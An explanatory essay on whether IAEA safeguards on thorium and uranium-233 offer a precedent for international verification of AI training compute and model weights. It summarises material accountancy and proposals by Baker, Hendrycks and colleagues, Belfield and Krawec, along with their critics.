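# Safeguards on thorium-bred uranium-233 as a precedent for controlling AI training compute and model weights

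## Thorium breeding, nuclear safeguards and AI training: the background

Thorium is a slightly radioactive metal that occurs in small amounts in most rocks and soils. It cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction by itself, but a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, which can sustain one and can be used as reactor fuel or bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, therefore keeps count of uranium-233 and, more loosely, of the thorium it comes from. Safeguards are the measures the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

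Some AI governance researchers see nuclear safeguards as a precedent for controlling AI. The most capable AI models are trained in data centres with thousands of specialised chips, and governments that agreed to limit such models would need a way to check each other's compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how inspectors handled this problem with nuclear weapons and what an AI treaty could borrow from them. Whether nuclear safeguards in general are a model for AI is a separate question from whether the record on thorium and uranium-233 adds anything to the much larger record on enriched uranium and plutonium.

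### How a reactor turns thorium into uranium-233

Atoms of the same element can differ in weight, and each variety is called an isotope. The number after the element's name gives the isotope's weight. When a nucleus of uranium-233 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Material that can sustain this chain reaction is fissile. Natural thorium is almost entirely thorium-232, which is fertile, meaning that it is not itself fissile but can become so by capturing a neutron.

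Thorium-232 becomes uranium-233 in three steps. Inside a reactor, a thorium-232 nucleus captures a neutron and becomes thorium-233. The thorium-233 then undergoes beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and emits an electron. A second beta decay produces uranium-233. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists only one other naturally occurring fertile material, uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium and becomes plutonium-239 by the same sequence of one capture and two decays. Making new fissile material in this way is called breeding.

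Thorium contains no fissile isotopes, so the first neutrons have to come from another source. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says thorium works as a fuel only together with a fissile material such as recycled plutonium. Once enough uranium-233 has built up, it can supply some of the neutrons.

One reason to use thorium is that it is plentiful. The World Nuclear Association estimates that it is about three times as abundant as uranium in rocks and soils. The advantage looks smaller among known deposits. *On the proliferation resistance of thorium-uranium nuclear fuel* (Ashley, Nuttall and colleagues, 2012) gave 6.5 to 7.4 million tonnes of identified thorium against 5.4 million tonnes of reasonably assured uranium, with no published figures for several countries, including China. Another advantage is that rare-earth mines already dig up thorium and mostly treat it as waste.

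Thorium's other attraction is that it can breed fuel. In its September *Bulletin*, the IAEA (2023) explained that thorium can yield more uranium-233 than the reactor consumes, both in water-cooled reactors and in molten-salt reactors, whose fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt. Proponents add that thorium fuel produces much less plutonium than ordinary uranium fuel.

Thorium breeding has not yet become an industry. The Shippingport reactor in the United States ran on thorium and uranium-233 from 1977 to 1982, and India built a 30-kilowatt research reactor fuelled with 600 grams of uranium-233 and plans to base a whole stage of its power programme on thorium. Japan and the United Kingdom have also shown interest in the past, according to the IAEA's *Thorium’s Long-Term Potential in Nuclear Energy*. China now has the most active programme. According to *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電*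 (2026), a commentary on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, a two-megawatt molten-salt reactor in Gansu province first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023, took on thorium in October 2024 and first converted thorium to uranium fuel in November 2025. A ten-megawatt research reactor is to follow, and then, by about 2035, a demonstration plant of around a hundred megawatts, roughly a tenth of the output of a large commercial reactor today. So apart from the United States' Cold War stock of uranium-233, inspectors and accountants have had rather little of this material to practise on.

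Uranium-233 is a weapons concern because it is what the IAEA calls a "direct use" material, one that can go into an explosive device "without transmutation or further enrichment". Enrichment raises the share of a wanted isotope, and natural uranium needs a great deal of it before it can be used in a bomb. Thorium is an "indirect use" material because a state would first have to breed uranium-233 from it.

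It is less clear how attractive uranium-233 is to weapon makers. Ashley and colleagues found two American episodes in the open literature. The US Army considered uranium-233 for an artillery shell in 1952 but switched to uranium-235 the next year, after tests at Los Alamos suggested it would not be satisfactory. In 1955, a US test explosion reportedly used a core of plutonium and uranium-233 and fell well short of its predicted yield, though Ashley and colleagues caution that the website reporting this gives no source. They list why the United States stopped this work as an open question. Advocates of thorium argue that uranium-233 is hard to handle because it forms alongside uranium-232, a contaminant whose decay products emit penetrating gamma rays. Ashley and colleagues weighed that argument and still concluded that it is "erroneous" to call the thorium fuel cycle benign.

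### How safeguards work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have voluntary agreements, under which the agency draws conclusions only about selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan have agreements that cover particular items and sites. Neither China nor India, the two countries with the most definite plans for thorium, is therefore required to place all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards.

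Where the full rule applies, the process begins with a declaration in which the state reports what nuclear material it has and where. The state also describes the design of each facility, and does so for a new facility as soon as it decides to build it. Baker points out that even a false declaration is useful, because a state with something to hide must then tell a much more detailed lie, which is easier to disprove, and may contradict itself by accident.

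Ore does not have to go on the list. The full set of procedures starts only when the material is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment and leaves the plant that made it. States that have signed an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement with wider inspection rights, also report on uranium mines and on plants that concentrate uranium or thorium. Once the full procedures apply, the operator of each facility has to keep accounting records.

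The bookkeeping is material accountancy, and it resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator divides the site into areas and measures whatever crosses the boundary of each. At intervals, typically once a year, the staff also measure everything that is physically there. They then close the balance:

**inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

The first three terms give the amount that should be present according to the books, and the last is the amount the staff found. The IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for".

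A hypothetical plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium-233, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg, so its books show 110 kg. The staff clean out the equipment, weigh and sample the material, and measure 109 kg. The inventory difference is 1 kg. It could as easily have been minus 1 kg, an apparent gain of material.

"Receipts" and "shipments" here cover every increase and decrease in material, including changes that happen inside a reactor. The accounts record breeding as an increase, under the code "nuclear production", and the burning of fuel as a "nuclear loss". The operator uses operating records, such as how much heat the reactor has produced, to calculate how much new material has formed. Nobody can measure the amount directly until the fuel has been removed and processed.

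Whether the difference should be zero depends on the form of the material. Most reactors hold their fuel in sealed, numbered assemblies, which inspectors can count. The IAEA treats any non-zero difference at such a site, such as 149 assemblies where there should be 150, as a problem to investigate. At plants that handle powders, liquids and gases, the IAEA expects a non-zero difference, because scales and laboratory instruments have errors, a sample may not represent the whole tank, and some material clings to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it. A molten-salt reactor, with its fuel in a liquid, seems to have more in common with these plants than with an ordinary reactor.

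A difference of 1 kg therefore means little on its own, so the operator, the state and the agency each compare it with the estimated measurement uncertainty. If the measurements in the invented plant are accurate to about 1 kg overall, the missing kilogram is unremarkable, but if they are accurate to 0.2 kg, it is five times the expected error and measurement error alone becomes a poor explanation. The comparison can show whether the difference needs explaining, but it cannot distinguish theft from a blocked filter or a clerk's mistake.

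The IAEA published expected uncertainties for closing a material balance at different kinds of plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. They are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for making uranium fuel, 0.8% for reprocessing uranium (recovering it from used fuel) and 1% for reprocessing plutonium. The figures are 4% for scrap stores and 25% for waste stores. There is no separate value for thorium fuel. These percentages matter more in larger plants, where they represent more material. If the 0.8% for uranium also held for uranium-233, a plant that processed 1,000 kg of it in a year would have an expected error of 8 kg. That is the IAEA's "significant quantity" of uranium-233, the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out.

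Inspectors check the operator's figures by comparing the facility's records with the reports that the state has sent to the IAEA, and then examining a selection of the material itself. According to Baker, much of this work is simple, such as looking at items, counting them, measuring their dimensions and tipping cans to feel whether they are full. Inspectors use radiation detectors and weight sensors to catch subtler substitutions, and the agency's laboratories analyse samples.

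Inspectors who check only a sample of items may miss a diversion (the removal of material from its declared use). According to the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA at the time planned such samples to have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion for a "high" level of assurance and a 20% chance for a "low" one. It usually limited the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

Containment and surveillance cover the time between inspectors' visits. A seal joins the movable parts of a container, such as a lid and its drum, so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Some seals are single-use devices with unique markings, while others contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and logs every opening. Cameras watch storage areas, and unattended detectors can count used fuel as it leaves a reactor. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nothing unexpected,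 inspectors can rely on their last measurement instead of repeating it.

A broken seal does not prove that material is missing, because someone may have cut it in an emergency or knocked it off by accident. The IAEA settles the question by verifying the material again, so seals and cameras supplement the material accounts.

### Eight kilograms and twenty tonnes

To decide how intensively to inspect, the agency needs to know how much missing material would matter and how soon it would have to detect the loss. The amount that matters is called a significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of a material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out, including an allowance for processing losses. Inspectors plan their work so that they can conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing from a facility over an accounting period.

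The timeliness goal is the target for how quickly the agency should detect an abrupt diversion. In the 2001 glossary, it depends on whether the material is direct-use or indirect-use and, for direct-use material, on whether it is still inside irradiated fuel, which is intensely radioactive and takes longer to process.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month; three months in irradiated fuel |
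| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month; three months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month; three months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | One year |

The goals roughly follow the agency's estimates of how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into weapon components. The estimates are days or weeks for separated uranium-233 and three to twelve months for thorium. The agency may set longer goals in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

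It takes 2,500 times as much thorium as uranium-233, by weight, to reach the amount that inspections aim to detect, and the agency allows itself a year to detect thorium but only a month to detect uranium-233. Other rules are also stricter for uranium-233. Operators report thorium to the nearest kilogram and uranium-233 to the nearest gram, combined with any uranium-235 in the same batch. The agency also weights materials by importance, using a unit called the effective kilogram, and a site that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram counts as a nuclear facility. One effective kilogram is 1 kg of pure uranium-233 or 20 tonnes of thorium.

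The IAEA also has rules for protecting nuclear material against theft, which are related to safeguards but separate from them. Ashley and colleagues note that these rules put 2 kg or more of unirradiated uranium-233 in the strictest category, the same threshold as for plutonium.

The agency generally monitors thorium lightly and the uranium-233 bred from it closely. Thorium is common and mostly useless to a would-be bomb maker who has no reactor, so tracking it closely would be expensive and achieve little. The danger begins at the reactor, and from there on the agency measures quantities in grams and time in months.

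### Training compute and model weights

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions. A model takes in text, images or other data as numbers and calculates an output by multiplying and adding them with adjustable numbers called model weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which begin as random values. In training, a computer runs the model on an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions the model produces useful outputs, and everything it has learned is stored in the weights.

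Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. It grows with the size of the model and the number of examples, and the largest models need far more operations than ordinary computers could perform in a reasonable time. Developers instead use AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. They link thousands of these chips in a data centre, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. A single training run can occupy all of the chips for weeks or months.

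Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and running one copy takes much less hardware than training did. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Others release what are called open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Baker considers treaty rules for training that depends on large numbers of specialised chips. One example is a rule that a training run must stop if the model's offensive hacking ability reaches a set score on an agreed test. Another is that a run with high-risk characteristics, perhaps training compute above some threshold, must be approved in advance by an independent safety auditor. To verify compliance, states might have to admit inspectors to their data centres and disclose where these are, much as they now disclose where their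 reactors are.

In the proposed parallel, the chips and the training run are the means of production and correspond to the reactor, while the model weights correspond to the uranium-233 it produces. Like uranium-233, the weights have peaceful and dangerous uses, do not exist before production, and can be removed from the site afterwards. Declarations of data centres would correspond to declarations of nuclear facilities, and a tally of chips and training compute would correspond to the material balance. Baker would have inspectors at the production step verify that the chips are at their declared locations and that nobody has tampered with the monitoring mechanisms built onto them.

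## The case for using nuclear safeguards as a model for AI

No international body inspects AI training today, and people who want one have looked to fields where inspection is already routine. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, proposals for international oversight of AI cite IAEA safeguards more often than any other model.

Supporters mean different things by the safeguards model. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, means an institution that would know where the biggest data centres are and could inspect them, though he thinks it would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Baker and several later writers also take the whole safeguards system as their model. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no side on whether AI needs such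 an agency and asks which of the IAEA's tools would be useful on their own.

### The track record of nuclear verification

Baker, who did his research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, looks for lessons in three families of nuclear treaty.

The non-proliferation treaties are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and five regional ones. They commit states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, and the IAEA checks compliance. In the arms limitation treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) capped their missiles, bombers or warheads and monitored each other, at first only remotely and later also through on-site inspections. The test bans depend on sensors that detect shock waves and airborne particles from nuclear explosions.

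| Treaties | Strongest system in wide use | Its known record | Weaker predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Comprehensive safeguards agreement plus Additional Protocol | Found undeclared activities in Iran | Comprehensive agreements alone missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits | Data exchange, on-site inspection and satellites | The United States detected a banned Russian missile | Mainly satellites; several accusations, mostly ambiguous |
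| Test bans | International network of 300 sensor stations | Detected all six known North Korean tests | Separate national sensors; a possible test in 1979 remains in dispute |

Baker's main finding is that the strongest widely used system in each family has had no known major failure, while some weaker predecessors missed serious violations. The worst misses came under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard contract between the IAEA and a state without nuclear weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the IAEA checks separately whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. The standard agreement was designed to check correctness and gave inspectors few ways to look for facilities that a state had not declared. Governments created the Additional Protocol after Iraq came close to a bomb by using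 such facilities.

"No known major failure" is more reassuring if states have often tried to cheat. Baker found no attempt in about fifty years to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under the comprehensive agreements, although seven states pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the treaty. The inspections may have deterred diversion, or building a secret plant may have looked easier.

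The stronger systems have faced fewer tests. Baker calls the Additional Protocols "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, and Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under one. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force had undeclared material or activities. The United States made its accusation about the Russian missile roughly five years after the missile's development began. Baker tentatively judges that this was soon enough, because Russia had not yet gained much from the missile.

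Some violations may also have gone undiscovered. Baker thinks there are probably few, because states want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, and a secret weapon provides neither. New governments also sometimes reveal what old ones hid. Still, he notes that Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons. The record is better evidence that these systems have not visibly failed than that they would catch a determined cheat.

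### Why Baker thinks AI training could be checked

Baker applies the nuclear safeguards record only to training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because algorithms and data, which also drive AI progress, are harder to track. The monitoring mechanism built onto each chip could be a log of its activity that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. He relies on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit as evidence that this is technically possible.

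States would also need to know where the chips are. In an appendix, Baker sketches a system to account for chips from the factory to the scrapyard. Instruments on the manufacturing machines would record output, cameras would follow shipments, and inspectors at data centres would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the matching chips. By his count, a state would have to get past three layers of defence to tamper with chips at a known site and at least five to run many chips at a secret one.

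He argues by comparison that states might accept all this. For each obstacle, he looks for a nuclear system that faced a similar or greater one but was still adopted and succeeded. If he finds such a system, he calls the obstacle "manageable".

Companies and governments will want to keep inspectors away from their data and software. But the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their own secrecy, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host put a soft cover over the front of an opened missile so that inspectors could count the objects underneath without seeing their design. An AI treaty would need a similar way to confirm what a chip has been doing without exposing the data on it. Baker treats this as research still to be done.

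**Cost.** The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres worldwide, and presumes that far fewer held cutting-edge AI chips. He then works out how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose there are *N* chips in the world and a serious violation requires *M* of them. A chip picked at random has a probability of 1 − *M*/*N* of not being one of them, so *n* picks will all miss with a probability of (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ. For inspectors to have a probability *p* of finding at least one, they need

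**n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)**

Baker sets *p*, the chance of detecting a violation, at 90% and *N*, the number of chips, at 2.5 billion, far more than existed when he wrote. Inspectors must then examine about 58,000 chips a year if a violation takes 100,000 chips, or about 580,000 if it takes only 10,000. For comparison, he estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during stocktaking, and they also check 25,000 seals. The burden could therefore range from less than half of the IAEA's to several times as large.

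He also estimates the work lost while chips are out of use. Even if every examined chip put a hundred chips out of use for a day, and AI chips produced the entire output of the world economy, the loss would be 0.006% of that output. His figure for nuclear inspections is 0.002%.

Baker warns that these calculations are extremely rough, and they cover only the inspections. Designing the monitoring mechanisms, building them into chips and running them would cost extra. His only comment on these extra costs is that research and a narrow treaty could "theoretically" keep the total acceptable.

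One objection is that no state has ever admitted foreign inspectors to check its AI training. Baker replies that nuclear inspection also started small. The IAEA first covered only research and experimental reactors, then all the declared facilities in a state, and began to look for undeclared ones after Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered. The superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspection of long-range ones. He therefore recommends setting up a limited system for AI early and giving it powers that are easy to extend. Ease of extension matters because the IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, but the ones that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

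Baker describes his conclusion as "qualified optimism", and the qualification is large. He argues that if researchers develop private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and if governments build a first system that can grow, arms control will already have solved most of the remaining problems. The first condition includes checking how someone has used a computer, which Baker acknowledges has no obvious analogue in nuclear verification. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that states will sometimes tolerate intrusive and expensive inspection, but much weaker evidence about whether inspecting chips would work.

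### Treating chips like enriched uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use the nuclear comparison differently from Baker, who is mainly interested in whether states can check on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and they want non-proliferation measures to keep powerful AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

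The first of the measures is what they call compute security, which aims to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They argue that compute largely determines what an AI model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. Their evidence is a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and the models' scores on standard tests. This correlation is strong, but it comes from comparing models that differ enormously in size, so it does not establish whether a later, more efficient method could reach a dangerous level of ability with a modest number of chips.

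A company selling high-end chips would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would visit buyers to check the chips' locations against the records. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits, and someone would verify that obsolete chips had been destroyed so that nobody could secretly resell them.

Unlike uranium, chips can also have safeguards built into them. A chip can estimate its position from how long signals take to reach it from several known points. The estimate is accurate enough to tell which country the chip is in, so the chip could shut itself down if it were taken to a country where it was not allowed. It could also stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed its authorisation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling but not to stop it.

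Hendrycks and colleagues treat model weights quite differently from compute. Because weights are information, they cite the secrecy around weapon designs as the precedent. They propose giving access only to staff who need it, vetting employees more thoroughly, and having intelligence agencies warn companies about likely attacks. These measures are meant to protect against well-resourced terrorists and disloyal insiders. They consider protection against a rival superpower implausible because it could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most US AI companies.

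They are more worried about deliberate publication, since nobody can recall a file once it is public. They suggest an international agreement, modeled on the Biological Weapons Convention, not to release the weights of models above certain levels of ability, such as that of an expert virologist. So even in a strategy that compares chips directly to uranium, the comparison with nuclear material mostly does not extend to weights.

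Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would cooperate out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its loose enriched uranium and chemical weapons because both countries would have been in danger if terrorists had obtained them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States could urge China to guard its AI chips for the same reason.

Much of this plan resembles export control more than safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the IAEA does not run nuclear export controls. States run them, partly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries. An AI agency would therefore also need governments to act together outside its mandate.

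### An agency and a treaty that support each other

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards for the largest training runs, monitor whether countries kept to them, and help members share in the benefits of AI. The last task is modeled on the IAEA's statutory duty to promote peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield also proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would correspond to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

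The treaty forbids its members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would likewise refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the new agency had not found compliant. A state that wanted the chips would have to accept inspections, and Belfield thinks this pressure would last because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years, so a state could not simply stockpile chips before breaking the rules.

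He argues that chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an advanced AI chip depend on a single company. All of those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The controls would cover only about one chip in 400,000, and a registry could start with reports from six companies.

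Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. His plan starts with joint testing of models and agreed standards, followed by remote monitoring and then trial inspections of data centres. He notes that the IAEA did not have its model agreement on comprehensive inspections until thirteen years after it was founded.

Belfield also answers three common criticisms. The first is that governments agreed on how dangerous nuclear weapons were but do not agree about AI. He replies that independent tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. The second is that the IAEA has failed, to which he replies that most assessments find it remarkably successful. The third is that AI is intangible software, while nuclear material is physical. Belfield concedes this for the finished model but not for the training run, which needs expensive equipment and a great deal of electricity. He calculated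 that if growth continued, a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and draw five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, which would be hard to hide. He therefore compares training to uranium enrichment and would have inspectors concentrate on the training process.

Belfield says his proposals would be "much less motivating" if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many sites. He also thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to the existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could still keep standards from slipping among its members, but it would give them little of the assurance about training in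 China that the comparison with arms control seemed to offer.

Other proposals follow the IAEA even more closely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the agency's monitoring system a "vital role model" and adapts almost every measure in it. The paper proposes physical audits of data centres in place of facility inspections, chips that report on themselves in place of remote surveillance, and the use of satellites and electricity data to help find unauthorised sites.

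### Borrowing one tool at a time

Krawec observes that critics usually reject an "IAEA for AI" as a whole organisation, citing differences in the technology, in enforcement or in the role of states. She thinks they overlook the tools the IAEA uses. Its safeguards department draws on three streams of information: what states report, what its own inspectors collect, and everything else, including news and satellite images. She attributes much of the system's strength to comparing these streams. She lists 24 tools across the three and looks for an AI equivalent of each, for both model development and compute.

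Krawec assesses each tool for four kinds of feasibility. Technical feasibility is how complex the tool would be to build. Institutional feasibility is whether one party could set it up alone or several countries would need to cooperate. Political feasibility depends on who would be interested in the tool and willing and able to use it. Temporal feasibility is whether it could be ready within about a year or would take years or decades. She works through three tools in detail and gives each an overall rating.

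Krawec gives a high rating to a database of public information. The IAEA's version, the Open Source Information System, searches the web for nuclear keywords and takes in new material twice a day, including news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts, each responsible for a set of countries, then confirm or discard the items, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. A version for AI could collect model releases, research papers, patents and shipping records for chips. Krawec rates the idea highly mainly because independent researchers with enough money could build the database from public material without anyone's permission. She accepts that its coverage would be incomplete.

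Krawec rates voluntary reporting **medium**. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about trade in uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI developers already do something similar by publishing system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec would like them to add incident reports, detailed results from attempts to make the model misbehave, and notices of outside audits. This needs no new agency, and companies have a motive to do it because openness may help them avoid stricter laws. She does not rate it higher because it works only as long as companies are willing.

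A physical inventory listing gets a low rating. In the nuclear system, this is the itemised list that supplies the closing stock in the material balance. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to network and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound but objects that no authority has the power to demand the list and check it. This tool would therefore need the "IAEA for AI", on which she takes no position.

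Her ratings reflect what she thinks could happen soon, not how much each tool would reveal. The inventory list, which she rates lowest, is the only one of the three that belongs to material accountancy, the core of nuclear safeguards. The database, which she rates highest, is a reasonable idea that doesn't depend on the example of the IAEA. It could help researchers notice a new data centre or a contradiction between two company statements, but it would contain little about a training run that a developer kept entirely secret.

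More broadly, Krawec advises copying the IAEA's practice of comparing public information with voluntary disclosures and outside inspections or measurements. She also proposes an international research programme on AI verification, perhaps inside an existing body such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The programme could work on common standards, because inspectors cannot verify compliance until someone has defined it.

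### What the comparison depends on

Proposals for a full agency depend on three premises, and most proposals for single tools depend on at least one of them. One premise is that the dangerous activity needs a scarce input. Baker explains that weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a nuclear weapon to obtain, and that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive. Advanced chips are not radioactive, but very few companies can make them. Belfield's agency, the licences that Hendrycks and colleagues propose and Krawec's hardware list would lose most of their value if developers could train dangerous models on ordinary computers.

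Inspectors also need to recognise the product. They can determine whether a container holds uranium-233 and how much, and compare the amount with the significant quantity of 8 kg. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent measure, and that testing them, unlike counting centrifuges, requires an inspector about as capable as the developer.

Belfield's substitute is training compute, because people often discover what a model can do only after training it. When he wrote, the usual threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and he expected it to rise so that it would still cover only the few largest models. Baker is more concerned that better algorithms will let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which would require lowering the threshold. Because the threshold might need to move in either direction, it is a weaker guide for inspectors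 than 8 kg of uranium-233.

The last premise is that the parties are willing to be checked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot enforce anything by itself, and predicts the same for any AI counterpart. Baker thought in 2023 that states would accept less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority, though he expected this might change. The nuclear powers had to make a concession too. They volunteered their commercial plants for inspection to calm fears that safeguards would put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. Krawec's public database is the only proposal here that could go ahead without anyone's consent.

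None of these comparisons is based on thorium or uranium-233. Baker mentions thorium once, in a footnote about major uranium and thorium producers that opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium, Belfield compares training to enrichment, and Krawec writes about nuclear material in general.

Breeding may be a closer parallel to AI training than enrichment is, because breeding and training both produce something new, whereas an enrichment plant sorts uranium that is already recorded. But reactors breed plutonium as well as uranium-233, and inspectors have far more experience with plutonium, so this similarity alone is not a reason to turn to the thorium record.

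## The case that the nuclear comparison misleads

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" can accept that AI is dangerous. They usually object that governments designed nuclear safeguards for a technology with unusual properties that AI lacks. They also worry about how widely the comparison has spread. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, describes it as ubiquitous in government rhetoric and notes that the US energy secretary has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

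Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, of the Georgetown think tank CSET, make this case in their 2025 AI Frontiers essay, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, that it depends on no input governments can withhold, and that its strategic value grows by degrees. They conclude that nuclear-style policy would raise false hopes of stopping AI models from spreading and put too much emphasis on weapons.

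### A technology with uses everywhere

The most consequential use of nuclear fission is the bomb. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about it are entangled with debates about weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology that spreads into most industries, as electricity did. Horowitz and Kahn expect its most common applications to be commercial, or military tasks such as supporting decisions. In mid-2025 they were unsure whether AI would really help unskilled people build weapons of mass destruction. They added that a larger supply of physics PhDs also makes such weapons easier to acquire, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. That comparison leaves out scale, because one model can advise any number of people at once, while a country trains physicists slowly.

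Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that AI has no line between peaceful and dangerous uses like the one in nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. The United States therefore pursues energy agreements with nearly 50 countries in which the partner receives reactor fuel and promises not to enrich uranium itself. In AI, they argue, a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

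The nuclear line is less sharp than this suggests. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that states settled it by negotiation. Thorium is especially awkward because the uranium-233 extracted from used thorium fuel is both reactor fuel and direct-use material, so the IAEA tracks it closely. The lack of a clear boundary between peaceful and dangerous material is therefore a reason for stricter safeguards and does not by itself make them impossible.

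Supporters of AI inspection can also reply that they want to regulate only the largest training runs. A rule covering every run above a certain size does not require inspectors to work out what the model is for. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, argues in Asterisk that separating military from peaceful AI is not the main challenge, because safety experts worry just as much about a powerful civilian system that does not do what its developers intended.

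Generality causes a different problem once an inspector is inside the building. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and recognisable from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, or how a leading company organises its most valuable work.

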